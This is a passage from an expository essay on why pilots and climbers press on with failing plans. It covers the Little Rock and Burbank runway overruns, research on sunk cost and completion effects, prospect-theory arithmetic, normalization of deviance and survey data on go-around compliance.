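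By 23:49 the captain was calling the approach "a can of worms". The first officer set the landing flaps at about 900 feet, although the airline required them by 1,000, and the crew never finished the landing checklist. At about 400 feet the aircraft drifted to the right. The first officer told investigators that he said "go around", but not in a strong voice. He said that when he looked across, the captain was intent on flying. The aircraft landed fast and ran off the end of the runway. The captain and ten passengers died.

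On the recording, the crew never discuss holding, diverting or abandoning the approach, which fits the idea that they were too busy to ask whether the plan would work. But a recording cannot capture unspoken thoughts, and the first officer evidently did consider going around. Both pilots had also been awake for more than 16 hours. The NTSB named fatigue and the stress of trying to land in those conditions as contributing factors, so its explanation includes the crew's goal of landing as well as their misreading of the situation.

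### Flight 1455 at Burbank

Nine months later, the crew of Southwest Flight 1455 could see the runway at Burbank in good visibility. They had to judge whether they could lose enough height and speed in time. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Brief* (2002), the controller had told them to keep to at least 230 knots to fit between two other aircraft. He then turned them towards the runway about 8 nautical miles out. When the board checked arrivals from the same side on two later days, 12 of 16 had joined the final approach between 9 and 15 miles out.

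The controller's approach clearance automatically cancelled the speed instruction, but more than a minute passed before the crew began to extend the flaps. The captain noticed a 20-knot tailwind on a cockpit screen, but the recording contains no discussion of it. When the final descent began, 3 miles from the runway, the aircraft needed a slope of about 7 degrees, instead of the usual 3, to land in the normal zone. By then the pilots knew that they were high and fast with a short runway ahead, but not whether they could correct this in time.

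The airline's manual required crews to go around if, at 1,000 feet, the aircraft was not "in the slot", the airline's term for a stable approach. Neither pilot made the required 1,000-foot callout, and the first officer pointed to the airspeed indicator instead of calling out the excessive speed or rate of descent. For the last 35 seconds before landing, the ground proximity warning system sounded continuously, first with "sink rate" and then with "pull up". The captain responded, "that's all right." He later remembered hearing only the first warning. The first officer heard both but believed the captain was correcting.

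The aircraft touched down at 182 knots with less than 3,900 feet of runway left. Boeing's simulations showed that it needed about 4,700 feet to stop, even with maximum manual braking.

Narrowed attention explains some of this. The captain told investigators that he had become "fixated on the runway" and could not say why he had not gone around. He said he had often gone around at other airports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southwest Pilot Takes Full Blame for Accident at Burbank Airport*. But he also told the NTSB that he knew the 1,000-foot rule and had been outside the airline's guidelines at both 1,000 and 500 feet. If he knew this at the time, he had not misread the limit, though he may have misjudged the danger of passing it.

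The interviews are weak evidence of what the pilots were thinking. The first officer told investigators that he felt the approach was stabilised, but also that it appeared to be "out of the slot". People explaining an accident afterwards may be unable to separate what they noticed during the approach from what they learned later.

### How pilots judge risk

Someone can see a threat clearly and still misjudge how dangerous it is. Orasanu and colleagues describe this with a loop of threat, risk and action. A pilot meets a threat such as a storm, judges how much risk it carries, and then either accepts the possible loss or acts to avoid or reduce it. The action changes the situation, and the loop begins again. Experience, confidence and company pressures affect the judgement of risk. A pilot may therefore continue because they have misjudged the storm's likely effects or their own ability to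 handle them.

Researchers asked pilots at a major US airline what came to mind when they thought of risk in their professional lives. The pilots mostly mentioned physical safety (79 percent of responses), followed by threats to their jobs or careers (16 percent). But they rated delays, costs and professional consequences as playing a part in their decisions more often than physical danger. Pilots may therefore get much more practice at weighing a late arrival than at judging when a storm has become too dangerous.

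In the take-off and Christmas Eve scenarios described earlier, only 41 percent of the pilots made the same kind of choice, riskier or safer, both times. Since 64 percent took the riskier option in the first scenario and 34 percent in the second, about 46 percent would have matched if the two choices had been unrelated:

(0.64 × 0.34) + (0.36 × 0.66) ≈ 0.46

The result gives no sign that some pilots are consistently bold and others consistently cautious. Captains and first officers did not differ either.

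In the take-off scenario, pilots drew opposite conclusions from the same information. Other aircraft had reported losing varying amounts of airspeed. Pilots who chose to go took the smaller losses as a sign that conditions were improving, and stressed that the storm was behind them and still eight miles away. Those who waited thought the variation meant the winds were unstable, and stressed that the storm was getting closer. Only 4.2 percent of what the pilots said concerned outside pressures such as the four-hour delay and the queue of 20 aircraft. This supports the view that pilots continue because they misread the situation, although they may be unaware of the influence of schedule pressure or may not mention it to researchers.

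Goal pressure is a more plausible explanation for the Christmas Eve results. Pilots who continued talked more about the curfew and landing at the planned airport than those who diverted did. At the first stage of the scenario, 68 percent of the pilots who eventually diverted had considered diverting, compared with 30 percent of those who continued. The pilots who continued may have had a stronger desire to arrive, or they may have started with the destination in mind and considered the alternative too late.

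### Experiments on confirmation and outcome bias

Experiments can test whether pilots still misread evidence when they have no goal to reach. In *Confirmation Bias in General Aviation Lost Procedures*, Gilbey and Hill (2012) asked pilots, students and orienteers to imagine that they were lost. Each person was given a map marked with an estimated position and chose which of three ground features would be most useful for checking it. A good check is one that could prove the estimate wrong. For example, a pilot learns little from seeing a road if there are roads everywhere, but learns a lot from failing to see a large lake that should be directly below.

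Participants tended to choose features that would fit the estimated position, a pattern known as confirmation bias. They had nothing to gain from being at that position, so goal pressure cannot explain their choices. Twenty-one orienteers did much better than the pilots, choosing the feature that could disprove the estimate 67 percent of the time, according to The Psychologist. Orienteers constantly check maps against the ground, so practice may help, though the group was small. A short presentation about confirmation bias did not improve trainee pilots' choices. Gilbey and Hill suggested this was because the trainees only listened and did not practise.

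*Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions* (Staufenberg, 2016) describes a later study of 754 pilots by Gilbey and Stephen Walmsley. Pilots who first heard that the weather was good rated the same conditions more favourably than pilots who first heard that it was bad. Pilots also showed outcome bias, judging a decision to be sound if they heard that the flight had ended well and dangerous if they heard that it had crashed. This bias could affect a pilot's next flight, because a pilot who has flown through cloud and landed safely may conclude that the decision was a good one.

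Gilbey told Staufenberg that explaining these biases to pilots had almost no effect. *Debiasing visual pilots' weather-related decision making* (2017) tested asking pilots to consider the alternative, which also largely failed. The pilots were judging described situations rather than making decisions in flight. In PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, Walmsley also urged caution about a related study of close calls, because its participants mainly flew smaller aircraft and had limited experience.

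### Whether clearer displays would help

If pilots continue because they misread the situation, clearer information should turn back more of them than if they continue because they want to arrive. The closest test of these two explanations is a simulator study by Wiegmann and Goh (2000), *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*. They asked 32 pilots without instrument ratings to fly a cross-country trip of about an hour. After 45 minutes, visibility fell from 5 miles to 2, below the minimum for visual flight. Five minutes later, 22 of the 32 were still flying on, which the researchers counted as continuing.

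Pilots who continued overestimated the visibility by 1.4 miles on average, which put their average estimate above the 3 miles that US rules usually require, while those who diverted were right on average. Visibility estimates were the best predictor of who would continue, followed by pilots' ratings of their own skill and how often they took risks. Ratings of personal and social pressures did not differ between the groups.

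This favours the misreading account, with important reservations. Pilots gave their estimates after the flight, so those who had continued may have raised theirs to fit what they had done. Both groups also overestimated the height of the cloud by more than 2,200 feet, yet ten pilots still turned back. The study was also a weak test of motives. Wiegmann and Goh acknowledged that some of the questions about pressure did not match the simulated flight, such as one about impressing passengers on a solo trip. Still, many pilots continued even though they had little to gain by arriving, which suggests that strong goal pressure is not necessary for pilots to press on.

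The study did not test a clearer display. Orasanu and colleagues wrote that displays showing trends in the weather "should be helpful", but they did not report a test either. The two accidents give some reason to doubt that such displays would help. At Burbank, a loud warning did not change the captain's mind. The crew also did not use their computer for calculating landing distances, although the airline's manual called for it when there was a tailwind or a short runway. At Little Rock, the second wind report corrected the first officer's error, but the crew still continued.

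When a clear display fails to change a pilot's plan, misreading may still be the cause, because an overloaded pilot can miss a clear signal. Motivation could also play a part even if a clearer display works, since a pilot who wants to land may favour the hopeful reading of an ambiguous report, and a clearer display leaves less room for that. To separate misreading from motivation, researchers would need to vary both the display and the reward for arriving.

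What a display shows may also matter. The Little Rock crew had to combine the wind direction, wind speed and visibility with a limit from the manual. A screen comparing the crosswind with the current limit would have made this unnecessary. At Burbank the pilots could see their speed and height, but as Berman and Dismukes wrote in 2006, no airline cockpit had a display that projected the aircraft's energy to its stopping point.

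### Whether "bias" only renames the outcome

Researchers who label a plan continuation error usually know how the flight ended, so "plan continuation bias" may describe an accident without explaining it.

Flight 1420 shows how much the label can depend on luck. The aircraft could not stop largely because its spoilers, the wing panels that put its weight onto the wheels after landing, did not deploy. Neither pilot had armed them. The NTSB calculated that with the spoilers deployed and steady, moderate reverse thrust, the same braking would have stopped the aircraft about 700 feet before the end of the runway. The crew would have made the same decision to continue, but probably no one would have studied it. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which even experienced pilots judged decisions more harshly when they turned out badly.

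Berman and Dismukes try to avoid hindsight by asking what a crew knew at each moment. They conclude that almost all experienced pilots in the same position, with the same knowledge, would be vulnerable to similar decisions and errors. The crews' records are consistent with this view. The captain of Flight 1420 was a chief pilot with more than 10,000 flying hours, and colleagues described him as conservative. The radar study at Dallas also found that most pilots close to the airport flew through heavy weather.

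In December 2018 another Southwest 737 overran the same Burbank runway, after the controller had reported heavy rain over the airport and an 11-knot tailwind, according to the NTSB. *'Inappropriate'* (Werfelman, 2022) notes that the crew had also received reports of windshear. A bed of crushable material, which the airport had installed after the Flight 1455 accident, stopped the aircraft, and nobody was hurt. The second overrun makes it harder to blame the first on one unusual captain, but two cases are too few to show what most crews would do.

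Berman and Dismukes's conclusion is a judgement based on 19 accidents, and the word "vulnerable" does not specify how many pilots would continue. The NTSB was more cautious about Flight 1420. It thought that some crews would have continued as the aircraft turned towards the runway, and others would have held or diverted. Even if nearly every crew would have continued, that would help to clear the pilots of blame, but it would not show that a bias caused them to continue. They might all have been following normal practice, which usually works.

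Reports of flights that ended safely offer a partial check on judgments made after accidents. Orasanu and colleagues cite an analysis of weather-related reports that private and small commercial pilots filed with NASA. It classified 35 percent as involving plan continuation errors, and in about two-thirds of those, the pilots themselves said they should have acted differently. They were not responding to an accident, but they were still looking back, and they had chosen to report something that worried them.

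Experiments answer the objection better because researchers can define an error before anyone knows how the flight will end. In Wiegmann and Goh's simulator the visibility was 2 miles, so a pilot who thought it was more than 3 miles was wrong, whether or not the flight would have ended safely.

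## Sunk costs and the pull of a nearly finished task

The pilots in that simulator had to judge the visibility themselves. But people also continue with failing plans when they have all the facts in writing, so misreading the situation cannot be the whole explanation. Most experiments on this concern money and business projects. They help to separate the sunk cost effect (the pull of what a person has already spent) from the completion effect (the pull of how little remains). Accounts of climbing and flying accidents tend not to distinguish the two.

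### The nearly finished aircraft

The best-known experiment is in Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked students to imagine running an airline that has put $10 million into developing a plane that ordinary radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is much faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money to finish their own plane.

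Other students read about the same competitor, but their company had not started developing a plane. An employee suggested spending its last $1 million of research funds on one like the competitor's. Only 10 of 60 (17 percent) would go ahead. Arkes and Blumer wondered whether these students expected a $1 million plane to be a poor one, so they asked another group about a $10 million plane. Again, 10 of 60 said yes.

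Students who read that the plane was nearly finished were also more optimistic about it. They put its chance of financial success at 41 percent on average, compared with 34 percent among students who read that their company had not begun the project. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led students to continue or whether they became optimistic to justify continuing.

In another version, the students judged a company called Acme from outside instead of imagining themselves as its president. Fewer said they would finish the plane, but 37 of 58 (64 percent) still did, compared with 2 of 37 who said they would start it. Personal involvement may therefore strengthen the effect, as psychologist Barry Staw's earlier work on responsibility for failing investments suggested, but the effect can occur without it.

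Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to the money already spent. But the company that had started had also finished 90 percent of its plane, while the other had not begun. The students may have been influenced by the $9 million, by how close the plane was to completion, or by both.

### Money spent with nothing left to finish

A field experiment by Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of sunk costs using theatre season tickets, which leave no project to complete. They randomly charged the first 60 people who bought season tickets at Ohio University's theatre $15 (the full price), $13 or $8. They then excluded six people who had bought as couples, leaving 54. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Everyone had the same plays to choose from, so the price they had paid seems to have affected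 how often they went.

The result is not very strong. The difference was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test, with fewer than 20 people in each group. A $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, and the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

Another of their questions is weaker evidence for a sunk cost effect than it first appears. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more, yet 33 of 61 (54 percent) chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer then asked other students to imagine winning a free choice between the two trips, and 44 of 86 (51 percent) chose the one worth $100. These students had spent nothing, so sunk cost cannot explain their choice. Perhaps they assumed that the more expensive trip would be better, despite being told they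 would enjoy the cheaper one more.

*Investigating Variation in Replicability*, a 2014 project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, repeated an earlier sunk-cost test with many more people. It asked them about going to an important football match in freezing weather. People tended to be more willing to go if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The original study had found only a marginal difference, but this was one of the ten effects, out of 13 tested, that the project replicated consistently.

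Climbers and private pilots invest time and effort as well as money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated an earlier study that had found a sunk cost effect for money but almost none for time. Their 821 American participants chose between projects to work on, with or without an earlier investment. The strength of the effect, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, was 0.23 for money and 0.32 for time, compared with 0.32 and 0.02 in the original study. Time already spent can evidently influence a choice, at least in an imagined situation.

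The broadest estimate comes from *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), which combined 100 samples from studies of monetary sunk costs. On average, people with a high sunk cost favoured the option they had paid for by 0.50 standard deviations more than people with a low one or none. For decisions about continuing a project, which are closer to a climb or a flight, the figure was 0.44, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.62. If responses follow a bell curve, this moderate effect means that a randomly chosen person with a high sunk cost would be more willing to continue than one with a low sunk cost about 62 percent of the time.

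Results also varied widely between studies. Roth and colleagues warned that their estimates are net effects that may include influences other than sunk cost, especially in decisions about continuing a project. One obvious possibility is that people are also influenced by how close the project is to completion.

### Varying spending and completion separately

To separate the effect of sunk costs from the effect of being nearly finished, researchers have to describe projects whose spending does not match their progress. One project might have used 90 percent of its budget when the work has barely begun, while another is almost complete after spending very little.

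Conlon and Garland (1993) varied sunk cost and project completion independently. They found that people were much more willing to continue a project that was nearly complete, and that the amount already spent made little difference once separated from completion. *The critical point*, an article published by the Project Management Institute, cites their argument that earlier research may have overstated the importance of sunk cost. Roth and colleagues list Boehne and Paese (2000), who also studied unfinished projects, among the researchers who think others have often confused the two effects.

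*Looking forward and looking back* (Moon, 2001) found that sunk cost and completion each influenced commitment to a project among 340 participants. The two also interacted, so the effect of money spent depended on how complete the project was. That effect did not rise in a straight line as spending increased. The interaction may help explain why researchers disagree about sunk cost, since two sound studies could get different results if they describe projects at different stages.

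These experiments suggest that much of the effect in the plane story comes from the words "90 percent completed". They do not rule out a separate effect of spending, which also appears in the ticket studies, where nothing remains to be built. They also make nearness at least as plausible an explanation as investment for the simulator result on the coastal trip. But the participants were choosing whether to fund an imaginary project, so the findings may not apply to pilots flying towards cloud.

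People also don't always stop when they can see what stopping would save. Meyer and Steyn described a troubled project at five different phases to 180 master's students in engineering management. Each description stated the return from finishing the project and its salvage value, which is what the company could recover by stopping. Despite their training in project management, most of the students chose to continue when the evidence was clearly against it.

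People may also be less open about a project's problems when it is nearly finished. *The Consequences of Completion* reports three studies that linked a high level of completion to decision-makers' willingness to conceal negative information about the project. If the same happens in a cockpit or a climbing party, the people who could call a halt may hear less bad news near the goal, when they most need it.

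### Why the last stretch feels most valuable

One explanation for the completion effect comes from prospect theory, a theory of choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by their total wealth or welfare. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size (loss aversion). Each further unit of gain or loss also matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity), so the difference between losing $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between losing $1,010 and $1,020.

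Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, argued that a goal can serve as the reference point for gains and losses. Collins repeats one of their examples in *Reference dependence*, an online text on behavioural economics. Sally and Trish both usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally aims for 31, Trish aims for 39, and both stop, exhausted, at 35. Despite the equal result, Sally has a gain because she beat her goal, and Trish has a loss because she missed hers.

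If the goal is the reference point, anyone still short of it is in the region of losses. The value of being at a distance d from the goal is then

value = −λ × d^α

Here λ is a number greater than 1 that represents loss aversion, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that represents diminishing sensitivity. The worth of the next unit of progress is the difference between two such values:

worth of the next unit = λ × (d^α − (d − 1)^α)

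A climber is 900 metres below a summit, with distance measured in units of 100 metres. With λ = 2 and α = 0.5 (a square root), being nine units short has a value of −6 and being eight units short has a value of −5.66, so the next 100 metres is worth 0.34. The last 100 metres takes the climber from −2 to 0, so it is worth 2, almost six times as much.

| Part of the climb | Worth if α = 0.5 | Worth if α = 0.88 |
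|---|---|---|
| From 900 to 800 m below the summit | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| From 400 to 300 m below | 0.54 | 1.52 |
| From 200 to 100 m below | 0.83 | 1.68 |
| Last 100 m | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The square root keeps the arithmetic simple but exaggerates the effect. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at about 0.88 from people's choices between gambles. With that figure, the last 100 metres is worth only about one and a half times as much as the first. The last 100 metres is worth more for any α below 1, but how much more depends heavily on α. An estimate from gambles may not apply to climbers' decisions.

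The pull of the last stretch comes entirely from diminishing sensitivity. Loss aversion does not affect the comparison, because λ multiplies every figure in a column equally. It matters once a person reaches the goal, because with λ = 2 the first unit beyond the goal is worth half as much as the last unit before it. A runner who has just beaten a target time therefore has much less reason to keep pushing than one who is about to miss it.

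Marathon runners' reports fit this account fairly well. *Goals as Reference Points in Marathon Running* describes a large field study of runners' satisfaction with their finishing times relative to their goals. Their satisfaction showed loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. It also jumped at the goal, which the standard curve does not predict. Such a jump would make the last step even more valuable. A summit seems likely to produce one, since few climbers who nearly reached the top of Everest would feel almost as satisfied as those who did.

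### The same curve with a different starting point

The psychology of sunk cost may involve the same curve. Arkes and Blumer used it to explain why someone who has paid for a ticket will go to a football game in a blizzard while someone with a free ticket stays at home. Suppose the ticket cost 16 units and sitting in the snow is as bad as losing 9. On the square-root curve, a loss of 9 feels like −6. If the pleasure of the game feels like +6, a person with a free ticket has no preference between going and staying at home.

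The person who bought a ticket starts 16 units down, which feels like −8. Adding the snow brings the total loss to 25, which feels like −10. The same snowstorm now adds only 2 to the felt loss, so going to the game comes to 6 − 10 = −4, which is better than the −8 from staying at home.

In this account, the buyer compares everything with their position before the purchase, so once they have lost a lot, they feel further losses less keenly. A climber who judges from the goal feels progress more keenly as the distance shrinks. Someone who has paid heavily for an expedition and is close to the summit could be subject to both effects at once, so more cold and fatigue seem to add little to what they have already lost, while the remaining metres seem to be worth a lot.

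Arkes and Blumer also pointed out that stopping makes the loss certain, and prospect theory holds that people find certain losses especially hard to accept. They suspected a simpler underlying motive, the desire not to appear wasteful. When they asked students which of two identical ready meals they would eat, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 meal and 2 chose the $3 meal. Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three later studies of waste by Arkes with 659 participants and got the original result in two.

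A pilot deciding whether to divert chooses between a fairly certain loss and an uncertain one, though whether the outcomes feel like losses depends on the pilot's reference point. Suppose the felt value of a gain is the square root of its size, and a loss feels twice as strong as an equal gain. A sure loss of 4 then feels like −4, while an even chance of losing 8 or nothing feels like −2.8, so a person would take the gamble. A sure gain of 4 feels like 2, while an even chance of gaining 8 or nothing feels like 1.4, so the same person would take the sure gain.

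O'Hare and Smitheram (1995) applied this idea to pilots deciding whether to continue into deteriorating weather. They presented the decision in terms of either what the pilot stood to gain or what the pilot stood to lose, and pilots were less likely to continue when they saw it in terms of gains. A pilot who thinks of a diversion as securing a safe landing may therefore be more willing to divert than one who thinks of it as losing the time and money put into the trip.

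This result is more relevant to flying than a question about football tickets, and it shows that the way a choice is described can matter even when the weather is the same. But the researchers supplied the descriptions, so the result doesn't show how pilots see the choice when nobody frames it for them, or whether that changes near the destination. The even gamble above is also a poor model of a flight, where the chance of a crash is small and the loss enormous.

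### When finishing is the sensible choice

A completion effect need not be a mistake. Suppose a plane costs $10 million to develop and will bring in $3 million. Nobody should start such a project. But if the company has already spent $9 million, it can spend $1 million more and receive $3 million, so finishing leaves it $2 million better off than stopping with nothing. The $9 million plays no part in the calculation. A manager should continue if

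chance of success × value of success > remaining cost + salvage value

The remaining cost falls as the work proceeds, so a project that was a bad idea at the start can become worth finishing.

The students' answers in the radar-plane experiment could make sense on this basis. At a 41 percent chance of success, spending the last $1 million is worthwhile if a successful plane would bring in more than about $2.4 million. At 34 percent, the figure is about $2.9 million. Many students may have thought a plane could easily earn that much. But the two thresholds are so close that the difference in optimism can hardly explain why 85 percent would finish the plane while only 17 percent would spend $1 million to develop one from scratch.

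In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical review of the research, Gwern argues that much of what people call sunk cost behaviour has reasonable explanations. Switching projects takes time and resources. A person who always drops the current project for a more promising one may never finish anything, and will learn little about what finished projects are worth. Gwern finds little evidence that such behaviour does individuals real harm, and thinks the convincing cases come mostly from organisations, where officials may keep a bad project going because it serves their own interests.

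Observers can easily mistake the reason for an animal's persistence. Older offspring need less further care before they are independent, so they are a better prospect than younger ones, and a parent may defend them more fiercely for that reason rather than to protect its past investment. Gwern describes an experiment with mice that separated the two explanations. Some mothers raised eight pups until researchers removed four of them a few hours before a male intruder arrived. The strength of the mothers' defence depended on their current litter, since these mothers defended no more strongly than mothers that had raised only four from the start, while mothers that still had eight defended more strongly.

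Past investment can also be informative. Gwern quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues (2007) that a larger investment usually means success is closer. Someone who has waited 15 minutes for a bus that comes every 20 has good reason to expect it soon, and would be foolish to leave because of the time already lost. But if the service may have been cancelled, a long wait becomes a reason to give up. The time already spent is uninformative only when the chance of success in the next minute never changes.

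People also seem to give less weight to sunk costs when they get practice. In a computer treasure hunt described by Roth and colleagues, players paid to sail to an island and then decided how long to keep digging there. Most ignored what the voyage had cost. Gwern cites this among several studies in which the effect weakened or disappeared when people could learn as they went. A climber or pilot who continues past a limit gets less useful practice, because most such decisions end safely and a bad one may be fatal.

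### Persistence and reputation

Some of the benefits of continuing are social. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, argues that social pressures explain sunk cost behaviour better than a flaw in reasoning. In three preregistered studies, people persisted to protect their reputation and relationships, especially when others had invested too or when sticking to a commitment would make them look reliable. The tendency faded without an audience or an obligation. Voters also rewarded decision-makers who stayed committed.

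People who persist for this reason may be judging their audience correctly. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, cite research showing that people put more trust in those who honour sunk costs. Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions*, found experimental support for the idea that continuing a failing project can also be rational for a manager with private information and an incentive to shirk, even though it looks irrational to the owner.

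Reputation is unlikely to be the only cause. Some students preferred the ready meal that had cost more, even though nobody would see which of the two they ate. But a guide with paying clients, or a pilot with passengers, has both an audience and an obligation. If Mattei is right, explaining the sunk cost fallacy to them would not help much, because they might understand it and still expect to suffer for turning back.

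### Why a cheap finish does not justify a late one

These arguments for finishing work best when stopping requires no further money or effort. A company that abandons a plane can stop spending on it that day, but a climber who abandons a summit still has to get down, and being near the top shortens only the remaining ascent.

In the earlier example, a party must be in camp by 18:30 and needs 3 hours 30 minutes to descend from the summit. Suppose it is 20 minutes below the top, and the descent from there takes 3 hours 20 minutes.

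| Decision | Arrival in camp if the time is now 13:30 | Arrival in camp if the time is now 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back at once | 16:50 | 18:20 |
| Go to the summit first | 17:20 | 18:50 |

In both cases, the party has made the same investment, has 20 minutes of climbing left and would get the same satisfaction from the summit. Any argument based only on these facts must therefore lead to the same decision at 13:30 and at 15:00. But if the party continues at 13:30, it gets down with more than an hour to spare, while if it continues at 15:00, it gets down 20 minutes late. Even if it turns back immediately at 15:00, it has only ten minutes to spare. To keep its one-hour margin, it should have turned around by 14:10.

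Continuing to the summit does add less danger from near the top than it would from lower down at the same hour. Going to the summit from this point delays the party's return by only 30 minutes, while going from the shoulder in the earlier example would have delayed it by three and a half hours. However, how much danger 30 minutes adds depends on how much time remains for the descent. A climber has to weigh the value of the summit against both the effort of reaching it and the extra danger of returning later. Someone who thinks only about the remaining effort leaves out the danger, which is the larger of the two drawbacks.

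The choice of goal also affects how close the end seems. If the ascent takes eight hours, a party 20 minutes from the top has completed 96 percent of the climb but only two-thirds of the round trip. On Heath and colleagues' account, a climber whose goal was to return to camp would feel less pull from the last few metres to the summit, although they did not test this on climbers.

Pilots are in a somewhat different position because their destination is usually also a place of safety. A crew ten minutes from an open runway in good weather may be ten minutes from safety, so being close to the runway is a sound reason to continue. At Little Rock the danger was at the runway, so continuing the approach took the crew closer to it.

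## How harmless exceptions weaken a rule

A pilot who ignores a limit and lands safely will soon fly another approach, and the safe landing may make it easier to ignore the limit again. The go-around is the best turnaround rule for studying this, because most airlines record flight data from ordinary approaches as well as those that end badly.

### How often crews go around

The Flight Safety Foundation estimates that about 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews go around from about 3 percent of those. For a million approaches, this gives:

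1,000,000 × 0.04 = 40,000 unstable approaches

40,000 × 0.03 = 1,200 go-arounds

40,000 − 1,200 = 38,800 approaches continued to landing

These are round numbers. In its 2017 final report, the Flight Safety Foundation says that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 percent of those. By those figures, crews break the rule 19 to 32 times for every time they follow it.

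The 3 percent compliance figure also depends on what counts as an unstable approach. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft fails any one of the criteria, but many flight data programmes report an approach only if it fails more than one. These programmes probably miss many minor exceptions, so compliance with the rules as written could be lower than 3 percent. However, a couple of airlines told the Foundation off the record that their crews comply almost every time.

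The 3 percent figure rests largely on conference papers from 2011 and 2013, and a newer industry-wide percentage is hard to find. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports that the UK's aviation regulator has seen a "concerning negative trend" in incident reports and airline safety data. The problem evidently persists, though the trend in incident reports may partly reflect more reporting.

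### From one exception to a habit

Suppose a crew reaches 500 feet in clear weather at 25 knots above its reference landing speed, when the limit is 20. The captain expects to lose the extra speed in time, continues, and lands normally. Next time, 25 knots will probably worry the captain less. The first officer has seen it work too, and will fly with other captains. If nobody at the airline mentions the landing, both pilots may conclude that the company doesn't mind. After enough landings like this, a pilot who goes around at 25 knots will seem overcautious, although the limit in the manual is still 20.

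In their Flight Safety Foundation article, Berman and Dismukes suggest that as pilots gain experience of deviating successfully, they unconsciously adjust their sense of risk and take greater chances. The UK Civil Aviation Authority similarly warns in *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) that crews and organisations can mistake a harmless outcome for proof that the margin was acceptable.

A safe landing is some evidence that continuing was safe, but it is very weak evidence. If each exception carries a chance p of an accident, then

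chance of no accident in n exceptions = (1 − p)^n

A pilot who continues 20 unstable approaches a year for 30 years makes 600 exceptions. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 each time, 94 percent of such pilots will never have an accident. If it is ten times higher, 55 percent still won't. So a pilot can't tell from a clean record which risk is closer to the truth. Data from the whole industry could distinguish them, because 38,800 continued approaches would produce about 4 accidents at the lower risk and 39 at the higher one.

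Managers can see the pooled data more easily than pilots can, but many don't seem to know what the data show. The consultancy Presage Group conducted a survey for the Flight Safety Foundation of 128 airline managers responsible for go-around policy or the quality of daily flying. Only 54 estimated how often their own crews complied, and their average estimate was 34 percent. Some may have worked for unusually compliant airlines, but most probably didn't. More than a third also disagreed that they debriefed every crew that had broken the policy.

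### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations come to accept such exceptions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In what she called normalization of deviance, people notice a sign of danger, review the evidence and decide that the risk is acceptable. They then judge the next sign by what they have already accepted. Each decision seems reasonable and looks like normal work to the people involved, but together the decisions can take them far from their original standard without anyone deliberately breaking a rule.

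Unstable approaches fit this account only in part. The engineers Vaughan studied formally reviewed the evidence before accepting it, while an airline crew usually lands and carries on without such a review. The Flight Safety Foundation uses the term more broadly, for a "new normal" that pilots, managers and sometimes regulators passively support, tolerate or approve. Pilots also generally know they are breaking a written rule, and many regret it afterwards, which suggests they have not fully accepted the exception as normal.

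### What pilots remembered

The evidence about regret comes from a larger 2012 Presage survey of 2,340 commercial pilots. Smith, Jamieson and Curtis (2013) explain in *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* that each pilot recalled an unstable approach from the previous five years and described what they had noticed, felt and discussed before deciding what to do. Some pilots had only gone around in that time and others had only continued, but Presage randomly assigned those who had done both to recall one kind of event or the other.

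The random assignment helps because pilots who always go around may differ in temperament or training from those who never do. But it determined only which memory pilots described, not what they had done in the aircraft, so it can't show that a particular state of mind caused a crew to continue.

These are some of the results for the randomly assigned pilots, from the Flight Safety Foundation's final report:

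| Average answer (scale of 1 to 6 unless stated) | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing | Statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 | Yes |
| Gut feeling for threats | 4.30 | 3.29 | Yes |
| Expected the company to support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 | No |
| Made the right decision, in hindsight | 5.74 | 3.51 | Yes |
| Total flight hours at the time | 10,077 | 9,495 | No |

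Pilots' memories of the approach itself differed most in perceived risk. Those who recalled continuing also scored lower on seven of the nine kinds of awareness that Presage measured, and on all nine when the comparison included pilots who had experienced only one kind of event. Flight hours made no difference in either comparison, so inexperience is a poor explanation.

Smith and colleagues report that pilots who continued the approach expected less company support for a go-around than pilots who went around, but only in the full sample. Among the randomly assigned pilots, the difference was small and not significant, and both groups expected strong support. Only 4 to 7 percent of these pilots said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, so fear of the airline's reaction seems unlikely to explain most of the continued approaches.

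Talk in the cockpit may matter more. About 56 percent of pilots describing a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 percent of those describing a landing. According to the Foundation, nobody announced a decision to continue in most of the crews that did so.

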